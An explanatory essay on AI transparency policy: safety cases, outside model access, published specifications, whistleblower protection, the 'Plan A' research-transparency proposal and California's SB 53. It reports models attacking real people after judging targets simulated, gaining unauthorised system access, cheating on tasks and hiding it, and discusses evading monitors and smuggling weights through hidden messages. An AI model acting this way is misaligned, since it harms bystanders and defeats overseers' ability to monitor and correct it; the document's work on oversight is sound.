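A bad test result can still weaken a safety case, even though a clean result gives it less support. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that the victims depend on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if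 asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

A lab can also cite how its models behave in ordinary work, where there is no test for them to recognise. This requires good monitoring, which has a mixed record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems because a misconfiguration had connected a test to the internet. The company found three of them afterwards by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January, until August, when it came across more transcripts while assembling material for METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

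Monitoring may also get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A current safety case should therefore include how often the model suspected it was being tested, an estimate of how much that changed its behaviour, and how much of the conclusion would still hold without the clean test results.

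### Whether labs would stop looking for bad news

A duty to publish safety cases, like a duty to report capabilities, gives a lab a reason to test less. The lab can also stop a worrying investigation early, or have staff talk about problems instead of writing them down.

The August report is evidence against the strongest version of this worry, because Anthropic used it to disclose several embarrassing things. Over eleven months, the company had run 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. As a result, it downgraded a safety judgment it had made in February. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, wrote that he had been wrong and that the company had revealed alarming information it didn't have to disclose.

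Anthropic's candour also brought it a bad headline in The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A rival with the same problem and no risk report would have avoided that headline, and other companies may have concluded that it is safer not to publish. A voluntary report also can't show what its writers chose not to investigate. Mowshowitz said his praise held only if Anthropic had not silently omitted the worst.

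Requiring every frontier lab to publish would remove the disadvantage for honest labs, but labs would still have an incentive to look less hard for problems. To counter that incentive, a published case would have to list all the lab's searches, including those that found nothing, and an outsider would need to be able to ask for more. Anthropic partly did this in April 2026, when it announced that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, could request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not requested a review of the August report. The fourth hacking incident suggests why it should, since Anthropic found the missing transcripts because METR was going to read them.

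## Outside access to unreleased models, published specifications and protection for staff

Three of the six demands would let other people check a lab's model tests and safety cases instead of taking the lab's word for them. Outsiders with access to a model could repeat the lab's tests, a published specification would show them how the model is meant to behave, and employees could point out what the lab had left out.

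### Ten thousand outside researchers

In a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo proposes giving ten thousand or more outside researchers access to a lab's internal models through an API, which lets people send requests to a model while the weights stay on the company's computers. The researchers would do alignment research and red teaming (trying to make the model misbehave), and the lab would monitor them heavily. The duty to give access would begin with internal use, so a lab couldn't avoid it by never releasing the model.

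Kokotajlo doesn't say who would choose the researchers, how soon they would get access or who would pay. A lab that chose them itself could leave out its critics. If ten thousand outsiders each used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, the bill would exceed $6 million a day at public prices. Academics with other work to do would probably use far less. Some of the computing power would come out of the lab's own research, but Kokotajlo wants labs to spend less on that anyway.

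### Who has had access, and for how long

Nobody outside the labs has had access on anything like this scale. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access is at the developer's discretion and has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. The first six rows below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of published times by the blogger miclchen, who used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The last three come from METR's *Updates* and its risk report on four companies.

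| Outsider | What they examined | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days |
| METR | GPT-5, August 2025 | Access 4 weeks before release, 3 weeks of work |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | One week |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity group | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days |
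| METR | Best internal models of four companies, February to March 2026 | Four-week assessment window |
| One METR employee | Part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, March 2026 | 3 weeks |
| One employee each of METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI's internal monitoring, October 2026 | 3 weeks |

The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most such tests. Of the six tests tied to a release, only METR's work on GPT-5 comes close to that. Testers with too little time may produce no result at all. Apollo Research, for example, received a first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release and, as miclchen notes, declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments would have taken too long to develop.

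Government institutes have tested the most models. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). CAISI, the American institute, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies frequently gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. An institute can also inform people about a model they can't use. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

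But AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI got its access back after 17 days. That is longer than most of the test periods in the table, so a similar interruption at the wrong moment would have prevented the whole test. METR, a private American group, published its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on the day the model came out, during the dispute.

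Companies have given selected organisations access for longer. Anthropic gave roughly 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that a later model, Mythos 5.2, is available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. These programmes show that a lab can supervise a few hundred outside organisations, and that outsiders can achieve a lot with a strong model and a clear task. They are poor evidence about alignment research, because the partners weren't given access for that purpose.

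Selection can also be opaque. A 2026 executive order asks developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get them. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a complaint that nobody has published criteria for becoming one. Public criteria would matter even more with ten thousand places, because without them access could become a reward for being friendly to the lab or the administration.

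### More people or deeper access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of model access:

- With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning.
- With grey-box access, the tester also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words.
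- With white-box access, the tester can examine all the internal workings and train the model further.

They also treat information about the model and time to test it as separate parts of access. They suggest that black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update, and white-box access with comprehensive information a large jump in capability. An ordinary API gives black-box access, so Kokotajlo's ten thousand might get only the shallowest access to the models that call for the deepest. An API can offer some of the deeper tools without handing over the weights, but he doesn't specify such an API.

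METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what shallow access can and can't do. OpenAI gave the evaluators the final model, a version it called "railfree", the raw reasoning and answers to key questions. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. More testers with their own tasks could have helped, since a model that had found loopholes in one set of tasks would still have to find them in another.

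However, they couldn't have settled METR's larger worry. The model cheated and hid its misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught it. If a later model seemed to behave much better, it might only have learned to evade the monitors. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test can't show whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Two people inside the company would probably be more useful for this than thousands outside it. The three-week visits to Anthropic and OpenAI came closer to providing that access, and each time a very small team found new vulnerabilities in the monitoring.

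Having many outside researchers helps most with problems that nobody thought to look for. In a small example from May 2026, an independent researcher found a flaw in METR's website that could have exposed unpublished data, and reported it for a bounty.

A wide programme would also need a rule against companies training on evaluators' tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies often decline to promise this. If ten thousand researchers sent their best alignment tests through a lab's API and the lab trained on them, its next model might pass without being any safer.

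### Misuse and leaks

The flaw on METR's website was discovered during a campaign by attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR (2026) found no sign that they had obtained sensitive data, although the flaw had made some of it accessible in principle. Two months earlier, someone had stolen a METR key to public models and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR hadn't noticed, partly because its ordinary work also used huge amounts. A lab that monitored thousands of red-teamers would have similar difficulty spotting an attacker, since someone paid to make a model misbehave looks much like one.

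Access to Mythos Preview was restricted, but Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group had gained access in the month the model was announced, partly because one member worked for a contractor. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

The risk grows with the number of users. If each researcher had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting someone else use their account (an invented figure), a lab with 200 researchers would have about an 18% chance of at least one leak in a year. With 10,000 researchers, it should expect ten leaks a year and would almost certainly have at least one. But the lab can close a stolen account, while someone who steals the weights can use the model indefinitely.

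Accidents can happen even if nobody steals a model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest tests after agents acted against real people during a cyber test. It resumed most of its work around the start of October 2026, with tighter internet controls and monitoring while tests ran, as described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If agents can act harmfully at a specialist government institute, they would do so more often with ten thousand researchers running them on university computers.

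Charnock and colleagues think labs can probably manage such risks with measures from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of each person's activity, and access limited to what each person's work requires. They admit this takes staff time and experience that labs may lack. They also warn that evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another.

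On balance, it is reasonable to give ten thousand researchers access to a version of the model with its safeguards on, because this would be not much more dangerous than a public release. A few hundred vetted people could use the version without safeguards, preferably in an environment run by the lab, and a few people could work inside the company. Until the safeguards were ready, only these smaller groups could safely examine the model.

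### What published specifications are for

Ball and Kokotajlo gave three reasons in TIME for publishing model specifications. Users could tell whether a behaviour was intended, and researchers could collect the unintended cases and learn from them. People would find problems in the specifications sooner, as they do when programmers publish their code. Most importantly, they thought, people have a democratic right to know the goals and principles of systems spreading through the economy and government.

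In 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions with rants about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed a rogue employee and published the system prompt, the hidden text that precedes every conversation and sets out the model's role. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* supports the publication because changing the prompt is the easiest way to bias a model, and nobody can do it secretly if the prompt is public.

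A patient manipulator would instead add the bias during training. A company writes a specification of the values it wants, people and AI systems turn it into thousands of questions with good and bad answers, and the model trains on these for weeks or months. A bias added this way could be much subtler than Grok's and wouldn't appear in the prompt. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish the specification too, but not the whole training process, which it considers impractical. A commenter on the post observed that much bias comes from human feedback and the quality of the training data, neither of which can be seen in a specification.

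Under the post's proposal, companies could black out dangerous passages, such as a list of bomb-making methods, if they explain what is missing and why readers should trust them. A company might have outside experts confirm that the passage contains only what the company says it does. This rule is stricter than the 2024 proposal's rule for safety cases, and it would work well for those too.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish specifications, and Anthropic also publishes the prompts of its Claude chat applications, in an archive that goes back to July 2024. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these changes, wrote in the spring that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish its chat prompts. xAI had published its prompts too, so he either didn't count it or thought it had stopped. Prompts can reveal small details of how a model behaves. For example, Willison quotes an instruction telling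 OpenAI's coding agent never to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. Presumably the model had been doing so, but the reason isn't clear from the instruction.

### Models that only staff use

The published specifications mostly describe products. Anthropic said its January 2026 constitution was for its general-access Claude models, and Ball and Kokotajlo described OpenAI's document as an outline of ChatGPT's ideal behaviour. A lab may well train its internal models on the same text, but neither description commits it to doing so. Labs do have versions that behave differently, and they give them to evaluators.

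The argument from users hardly applies to an internal model, since outsiders can't compare its behaviour with the published specification unless they also have access to the model. The democratic argument applies more strongly, because an internal model may be the most capable one anywhere. In the AI Futures Project's war games, the outcome of the struggle for control sometimes depends on whether the specification requires a superintelligence to obey the chief executive in everything, or only when orders are ethical and go through normal company procedures. A lab could address this concern by stating, for each model it uses internally, whether the public specification applies and how the model's own instructions differ.

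A company should also announce changes to its specification before it trains on them. The AI Futures Project considers a chief executive who rewrites the specification at the last moment, and it hopes that a well-aligned superintelligence would refuse. That hope is a weak safeguard, especially for people who doubt that the system will be aligned.

### Employees as a check on false reports

A company could also publish one specification and train on another. The AI Futures Project relies on ordinary corporate law and whistleblowers to prevent this. A member of the alignment team would report the secret version and receive a reward, and the company would face at least securities fraud charges.

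Ball and Kokotajlo based their proposal for protecting whistleblowers on the final version of SB 1047, which they thought "reasonably close to the ideal". Under that bill, a developer could not have stopped employees from telling California's Attorney General or Labor Commissioner that the company was breaking the bill's rules, or punished them for doing so. The bill would also have protected employees who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, if they had reasonable cause to believe it, even if the company had broken no rule. Later state laws have their own versions of these protections. METR also wants much stronger whistleblower protection, as assurance that labs follow their stated policies on models the public can't see.

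Many misleading reports would fall outside such a law. If Tern, the invented lab, cut the time allowed for a research test to avoid having to post the score, it wouldn't break any law, and a low score on a research test isn't an extreme risk. Any engineer who ran the test would know the time had been cut, but an outsider would see no report and have no reason to ask for one.

Kokotajlo demands that labs encourage their staff to comment publicly without vetting, which would help in cases like this. An employee could say that the tests were too easy or that the conclusion was overconfident without having to show wrongdoing. The criticism would also reach the public directly, which matters if he is right that the White House might side with the company against a whistleblower.

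However, encouraging criticism does little to protect critics. A critic may still lose a promotion, and many employees own shares that would fall in value if their criticism were persuasive. When only a few dozen people know about a model, even an anonymous critic is easy to identify. Staff criticism is therefore weakest as a check on the most secret projects, and silence from staff is little evidence that a report is true.

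Labs also have a fair reason to vet posts, since an engineer might reveal how to get past a safeguard. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's June evaluation, but METR had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential information and not change METR's conclusions about risk. As a compromise, a lab could give employees the same promise in writing, set a deadline of a few days for each review, and let them say publicly whenever it had removed something.

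## Making nearly all AI research public

Plan A, the deal in *AI 2040* between the United States and China to delay superintelligence, depends on a policy called total research transparency. Companies would publish nearly all their frontier research as they did it, including code, experiments and training runs. They would keep secret the model weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information.

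According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Neither government trusts the other, so each must check how the other uses its AI chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The governments look for the enormous datacentres that hold most existing chips and trace the rest through sales records. The team thinks this would find about 98.5% of existing chips. Those chips and all new ones go to sites where each side has auditors.

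The two governments would still have to decide who else may see the research.

### Four options

The team set three requirements. Each government must be able to verify the deal without trusting the other, the weights must be safe from theft, even by a hostile state, and the public must still be able to use frontier models. The team found four arrangements that it thinks meet these requirements.

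- Total research transparency: companies publish nearly everything except the weights and some of the data.
- Filtered transparency: researchers work inside a guarded site with American and Chinese auditors. The auditors' reports can leave once both sides have approved them and blacked out what they want to hide. Researchers can also leave, and the weights go to the datacentres that serve customers.
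- Algorithmic security: researchers and auditors stay on the site and can't communicate with anyone outside. Only the weights leave.
- Shutdown: governments ban AI research that needs a lot of computing power, as they do for about six months of 2029 in the scenario.

The table includes the team's estimates of how many algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods for designing and training models) would reach covert projects.

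| Option | New training runs? | Could the public judge safety cases? | Algorithmic secrets leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Yes | Yes, in detail | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Yes | Depends on the redactions | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Yes | No | About 14% |
| Shutdown | No | No new cases to judge | No new secrets to leak |

The team calls these figures very rough and would like security experts to make better ones. The first figure is below 100%, presumably because some progress comes from large datasets, which would stay secret.

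If the figures are roughly right, they support the argument for openness. Filtered transparency would leak about 70% as much as publishing everything, because researchers remember what they learn and take it home. Companies would therefore give up most public scrutiny for only a modest gain in secrecy. To cut the leak to 14%, they would have to confine their researchers. But the estimates don't account for when a method leaks. A covert project gains much less from a method that leaks after two years than from one it can read the same day, so filtered transparency may protect more than the table suggests.

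### Following one experiment

Suppose Tern, the invented lab from earlier sections, tries a new training method under total research transparency.

1. Tern runs the experiment in its own datacentre, on a research campus that it shares with other companies. American and Chinese monitoring devices record what the chips do.
2. Some of the records go into an opaque internal database. It holds the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while it works), some datasets and some training settings. No human can look at it directly, not even Tern's staff.
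3. Everything else, including the code, the prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning, goes into a transparent internal database. Only people on the campus can read it directly.
4. Anyone outside can request something from the transparent internal database, and what they receive also goes into a public database that everyone can read. This database logs everything that enters or leaves the campus, including what Tern's own researchers do from outside.
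5. Outsiders can also rent computing power on the campus. They can test Tern's half-trained model, watch the training figures or have an AI search the internal records and write a report.
6. When the model is ready, its weights go to a separate inference datacentre, which runs finished models for customers. It runs only approved models. Customers can send in any request, but only verified model outputs can come out.

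Kokotajlo told Lawfare that limiting the bandwidth between chips would make an inference datacentre extremely inefficient for training. Without that limit, a company could train a secret model in the datacentres where it serves customers.

Users' privacy would depend on what they use a model for. AI systems that do AI research would have to run on the research campus, under strict controls. Inference datacentres would keep logs of other dangerous work, such as designing chip-making equipment or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics. Companies could choose to keep no records of ordinary uses, such as legal advice or chat, but only with models behind the frontier.

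### What one megabyte a second protects

Outsiders can request anything in the transparent internal database, so a thief might try to smuggle out model weights among legitimate requests. The plan therefore limits total outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. Users bid for shares of that capacity in a continuous auction, and everyone gets a free copy of whatever the winners download.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill one terabyte, or a million megabytes. Sending it at one megabyte a second would take about 11.6 days, or longer if the thief could use only part of that bandwidth.

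| Thief's share of outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11.6 days |
| 10% | 116 days |
| 1% | 3.2 years |
| 0.1% | 32 years |

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that sending the weights out over the network would take decades. For a one-terabyte model, this is true only if other safeguards limit the thief to roughly a thousandth of the channel's bandwidth. If the thief could use all of it, the transfer would take decades only for a model hundreds of times larger.

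A thief who used the whole channel for eleven days would be easy to notice, so a thief would more likely hide pieces of the weights in reports that look innocent. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the team concedes a cheat could do research through messages hidden in monitored channels. The commenter wanted a measured limit on how much hidden data could get through, and said that nobody was working on one. As the table shows, the theft would take three years if hidden data made up 1% of the channel, and thirty-two years if it made up 0.1%.

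The cap is also only one layer of protection. It can't cover the transfer of weights to the inference datacentres, which needs a fast connection, and guards would still have to search people for USB drives. It doesn't protect ideas either, because one megabyte holds about 500 pages of plain text, and someone could send out a full description of a new training method in a fraction of a second.

### What the team hopes to gain

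The team wants nearly all research published mainly because it expects this to improve regulation. Under the deal, governments would have to keep deciding which abilities are too dangerous to build and which training methods to ban. If officials were the only outsiders who could see the research, they would depend on the companies for advice. Rival companies could help by reporting each other's recklessness, but they would all have an interest in playing down dangers that might lead to rules for the whole industry. If the research were public, anyone could analyse the risks, and courts could check whether a regulator had acted reasonably.

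On Lawfare, Kokotajlo added that a regulator might come under the companies' influence or bully a company it disliked. He said the bullying would be easier to spot if outsiders could see that an unpunished rival was doing the same thing as the punished company. He complained that OpenAI was releasing details of its agents' attack on Hugging Face a few at a time. If the records had been public, he said, there would already have been a much richer discussion of what went wrong.

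Plan A would also let many more people do alignment research. Most people with the right expertise work outside the leading companies and can't study the newest models or evidence. Under the plan, they could rent time on the same machines that the companies' own staff use. A university couldn't rent as much time as a large company, but it would get a free copy of everything the company took off the machines.

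Publishing the research would also make it easier to verify that companies were following the rules. A company that wanted to cheat might guess what a small team of auditors would check, but not what everyone in the world would look for. Cotra, who supports the idea on her blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks the rules could then be less precise. For example, many companies say they don't intend to put "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning. An auditor would struggle to enforce this vague promise, but researchers at rival companies could see what was happening and object in real time.

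Publication should also make it harder to train a secret loyalty into a model. Kokotajlo's example is a chatbot with 100 million American users that subtly promotes the political views of the company's leaders. The team thinks total research transparency would almost eliminate this danger, because every step of training would leave a public record. That seems too strong, because some of the training data would be in the opaque database, where a manipulator would have good reason to hide the bias. Finding it there would require a reliable way to search data that nobody can read.

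The claim that publication would weaken the race for better algorithms has become more modest since July. The argument is that a company has less reason to look for an advantage that its rivals will immediately share. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that being first would still have some value. Another said that publishing might attract researchers, who like getting credit for their discoveries. According to that commenter, Romeo Dean of the AI 2040 team found this compelling and conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. A third commenter argued that the field has advanced so far through free sharing, citing Google's paper on the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success.

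### Bad rules or secret projects

The team accepts that published algorithms would help covert projects. It recommends publishing them anyway, because it considers bad regulation the greater danger.

This judgement depends on how far a covert project could get. When a reader asked why such a project would be so slow, a member of the AI Futures Project team replied that it would have the computing power of about 500,000 H100s (a standard AI chip). The declared projects would have the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029 and would use roughly half for AI research, giving them about 200 times as much computing power for research as the covert project.

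Kokotajlo guessed on Lawfare that ten times as much computing power makes research about three times as fast. By that rule, a year of research would take the covert project about 12 years. This is close to Alexander's report that the team expects a covert project to need more than a decade. The calculation doesn't include help from published algorithms, which could shorten that time considerably.

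It would also fail if someone found a way to build superintelligence with very little computing power. One commenter thought this was likely, and wanted the United States and China to restrict AI research to people with security clearances, much as governments restrict knowledge of nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and safety cases, and that restricting speech is bad for the usual reasons. He was open to a tougher version if there was enough political will and a way to limit the harm.

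Another participant pointed out that if the two governments had people in each other's labs, both would learn about a very efficient algorithm even if it wasn't published, and either could then run it in secret. The first commenter still thought it would be better if only two governments had the algorithm, but put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even then. So secrecy would mostly delay the danger, and it would do more to stop small groups than governments.

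The team would protect against leaks mainly by having companies develop fewer new algorithms. Under Plan A, regulators would steer companies towards improving their models with more computing power, which governments can count and control. When a commenter warned that companies would invest less in research they had to give away, the team called this "a feature, not a bug".

However, regulators can ban a dangerous method only after somebody has discovered it, and by then it would already be public. As with capability reports, a short, fixed delay before publication would give regulators a chance to examine the method first.

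### Security against visibility

Better security can make it harder for outsiders to know what a company is doing. Marsh writes in his guest post for the AI Futures Project that datacentres secure enough to resist a state would greatly reduce the risk of someone stealing model weights, but would also hide AI progress and make a secret intelligence explosion more likely, because "bad security is kind of like transparency". He adds that good security might intensify the race, since a company has more reason to build a better model if it doesn't expect thieves to take it quickly.

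This is partly true, but very few people learn anything from a theft. A foreign intelligence service that breaks into a lab won't tell Congress or the public what it finds, and it may also take the model weights. Weak security therefore does little for democratic oversight, while a public log gives everyone the same information.

Plan A tries to resolve the conflict by giving weights the strongest security available and ideas almost none. This makes sense because a terabyte of weights is much harder to smuggle out than a method a researcher can memorise. The team also thinks that protecting algorithms from a determined state would be incredibly difficult, so a company that tried might keep its secrets from the public but still lose them to spies.

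The more serious problem is that nobody can take back a published idea. One commenter argued that since there are plausible arguments both for openness and for tighter security, governments should prefer policies they can change later. Plan A does this for computing power. According to Rodriguez and Cox's account of an interview with Kokotajlo, one of the plan's four principles is that progress should be reversible, so the new datacentres built under the deal would be destroyed if it collapsed, but the published algorithms would survive. Another commenter worried that a collapse would leave dozens of labs able to build superintelligence, compared with perhaps one or two today.

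### Who settles disputes

Publication would show everyone what a company was doing, but somebody would still have to decide whether to allow it. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The president and Xi Jinping threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

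One critic, in an essay asking whether *AI 2040* is actually a deal, objects that this leaves the decision to whoever has more power, when an agreement is supposed to restrict that kind of bargaining. If the leaders can't agree, their last resort is to destroy datacentres, and the critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Plan A would give both governments access to kill switches for the new datacentres.

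Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He argued that public research and a shared ability to destroy datacentres would be a significant improvement on the present even without one. The critic answered that governments would be less likely to sign without a procedure, because they would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for a definite danger from their greatest rival. The critic also thought the threat would work less well than nuclear deterrence, because radar can detect a missile launch, but a government would have to rely on experts who disagree to judge whether a rival was racing to superintelligence.

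Publication would add many disagreements to the ones that, as Kokotajlo rightly says, the two countries would have even without a deal. Some would be about publication itself. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company whose model seems to have become smarter after a change to its training data. The company publishes a paper, but academics complain that it is too vague to reproduce. By the time the 200 people at the American regulator have raised the matter, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. The commenter doubted that such rules would slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

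### Privacy

The critical essay on *AI 2040* also warns about surveillance. To verify the deal, governments could tap into nearly all AI computing, and the scenario assumes that by then almost everything people do will involve AI. According to the essay, only the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, about one millionth of the total, could serve customers with a guarantee that nobody keeps their data. Another 100 million could offer only a probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion would offer none. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, so people couldn't avoid monitoring by running one on their own machines.

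Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, except perhaps a shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how they trained it. He said Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with much more private use. He agreed that terrorists would probably engineer pandemics eventually without the ban, but thought stronger defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

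Another participant noted that governments can already demand many conversations from AI companies. Someone else replied that governments currently have to go through the company, while Plan A would give them access to the hardware. This difference is important because a company can refuse or challenge a demand.

Most of this objection is about monitoring customers, which a country could largely separate from publishing research. If limits on bandwidth between chips are enough to prevent secret training, inspectors don't have to read anyone's conversations to prevent it. But they would need to read some conversations to catch people using AI for secret AI research or for weapons.

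### Whether companies and governments would accept it

The team admits that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, such as tests of how often a model misbehaves. Total research transparency would show a bad result to everyone, rather than only to auditors and perhaps other companies, as under filtered transparency. The plan would partly remedy this by letting outsiders rent computing power on the campus and run the tests themselves.

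The team expects leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan, and their resistance may be harder to overcome. Cotra agrees in Planned Obsolescence that the plan would nearly wipe out the companies' extremely valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She therefore thinks governments will most likely adopt a more limited system that relies on outside auditors. METR already develops such audits, and the limits on its study of four companies are one reason she would like more openness.

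China might not want the deal either. The critical essay on *AI 2040* puts the American lead at about eight months and points out that China leads in robots, batteries and electricity. A confident China might not believe it needs an invasive treaty to keep up. Kokotajlo accepted that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but said it would give the United States more reason to want a deal.

The authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox. By early August, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate from 15% to 18% after the Hugging Face incident. In the scenario, almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he regretted not including more serious domestic regulation first, because it might be easier to achieve and would make China more likely to agree.

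## What California's SB 53 requires

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first American law of its kind. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, notes that the law leaves out the annual outside audits and the kill switch that SB 1047 would have required. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies take part in third-party audits, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

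### Who and what the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". Most of the important duties apply only to large frontier developers.

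Revenue is a poor test for a secret project. A start-up could spend billions of investors' dollars on training, sell nothing and stay under the revenue limit. It would have to report serious incidents and publish some basic facts when it released a model, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or have to tell the state about internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a limit based on research spending, which would cover such a start-up.

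The law is about catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
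- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers models that only staff use, because the risk can come from developing, storing or using a model as well as from releasing it. But it leaves out Kokotajlo's worry about power, since if executives used an obedient model to take over a government, the model wouldn't be evading anyone's control. Faster AI research counts only if it makes one of the listed harms more likely.

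### What a lab must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. SB 53 doesn't specify what these thresholds and practices must be, and the company can change them as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. The company could therefore raise a threshold on the day a model reached it and explain the change up to 30 days later.

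Frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Every report must include basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information is enough.

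Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Sharing it mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. Giving partners access to Mythos Preview probably would count as deployment, because they used it to protect their own software. Use by the company's own staff is not deployment under SB 53, though many of the laws that Stix and colleagues studied could be read to cover it.

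Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules are stricter than Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 proposal, but nobody has a duty to check the redacted passages.

The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a company at the revenue limit. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers.

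### Which incidents a lab must report

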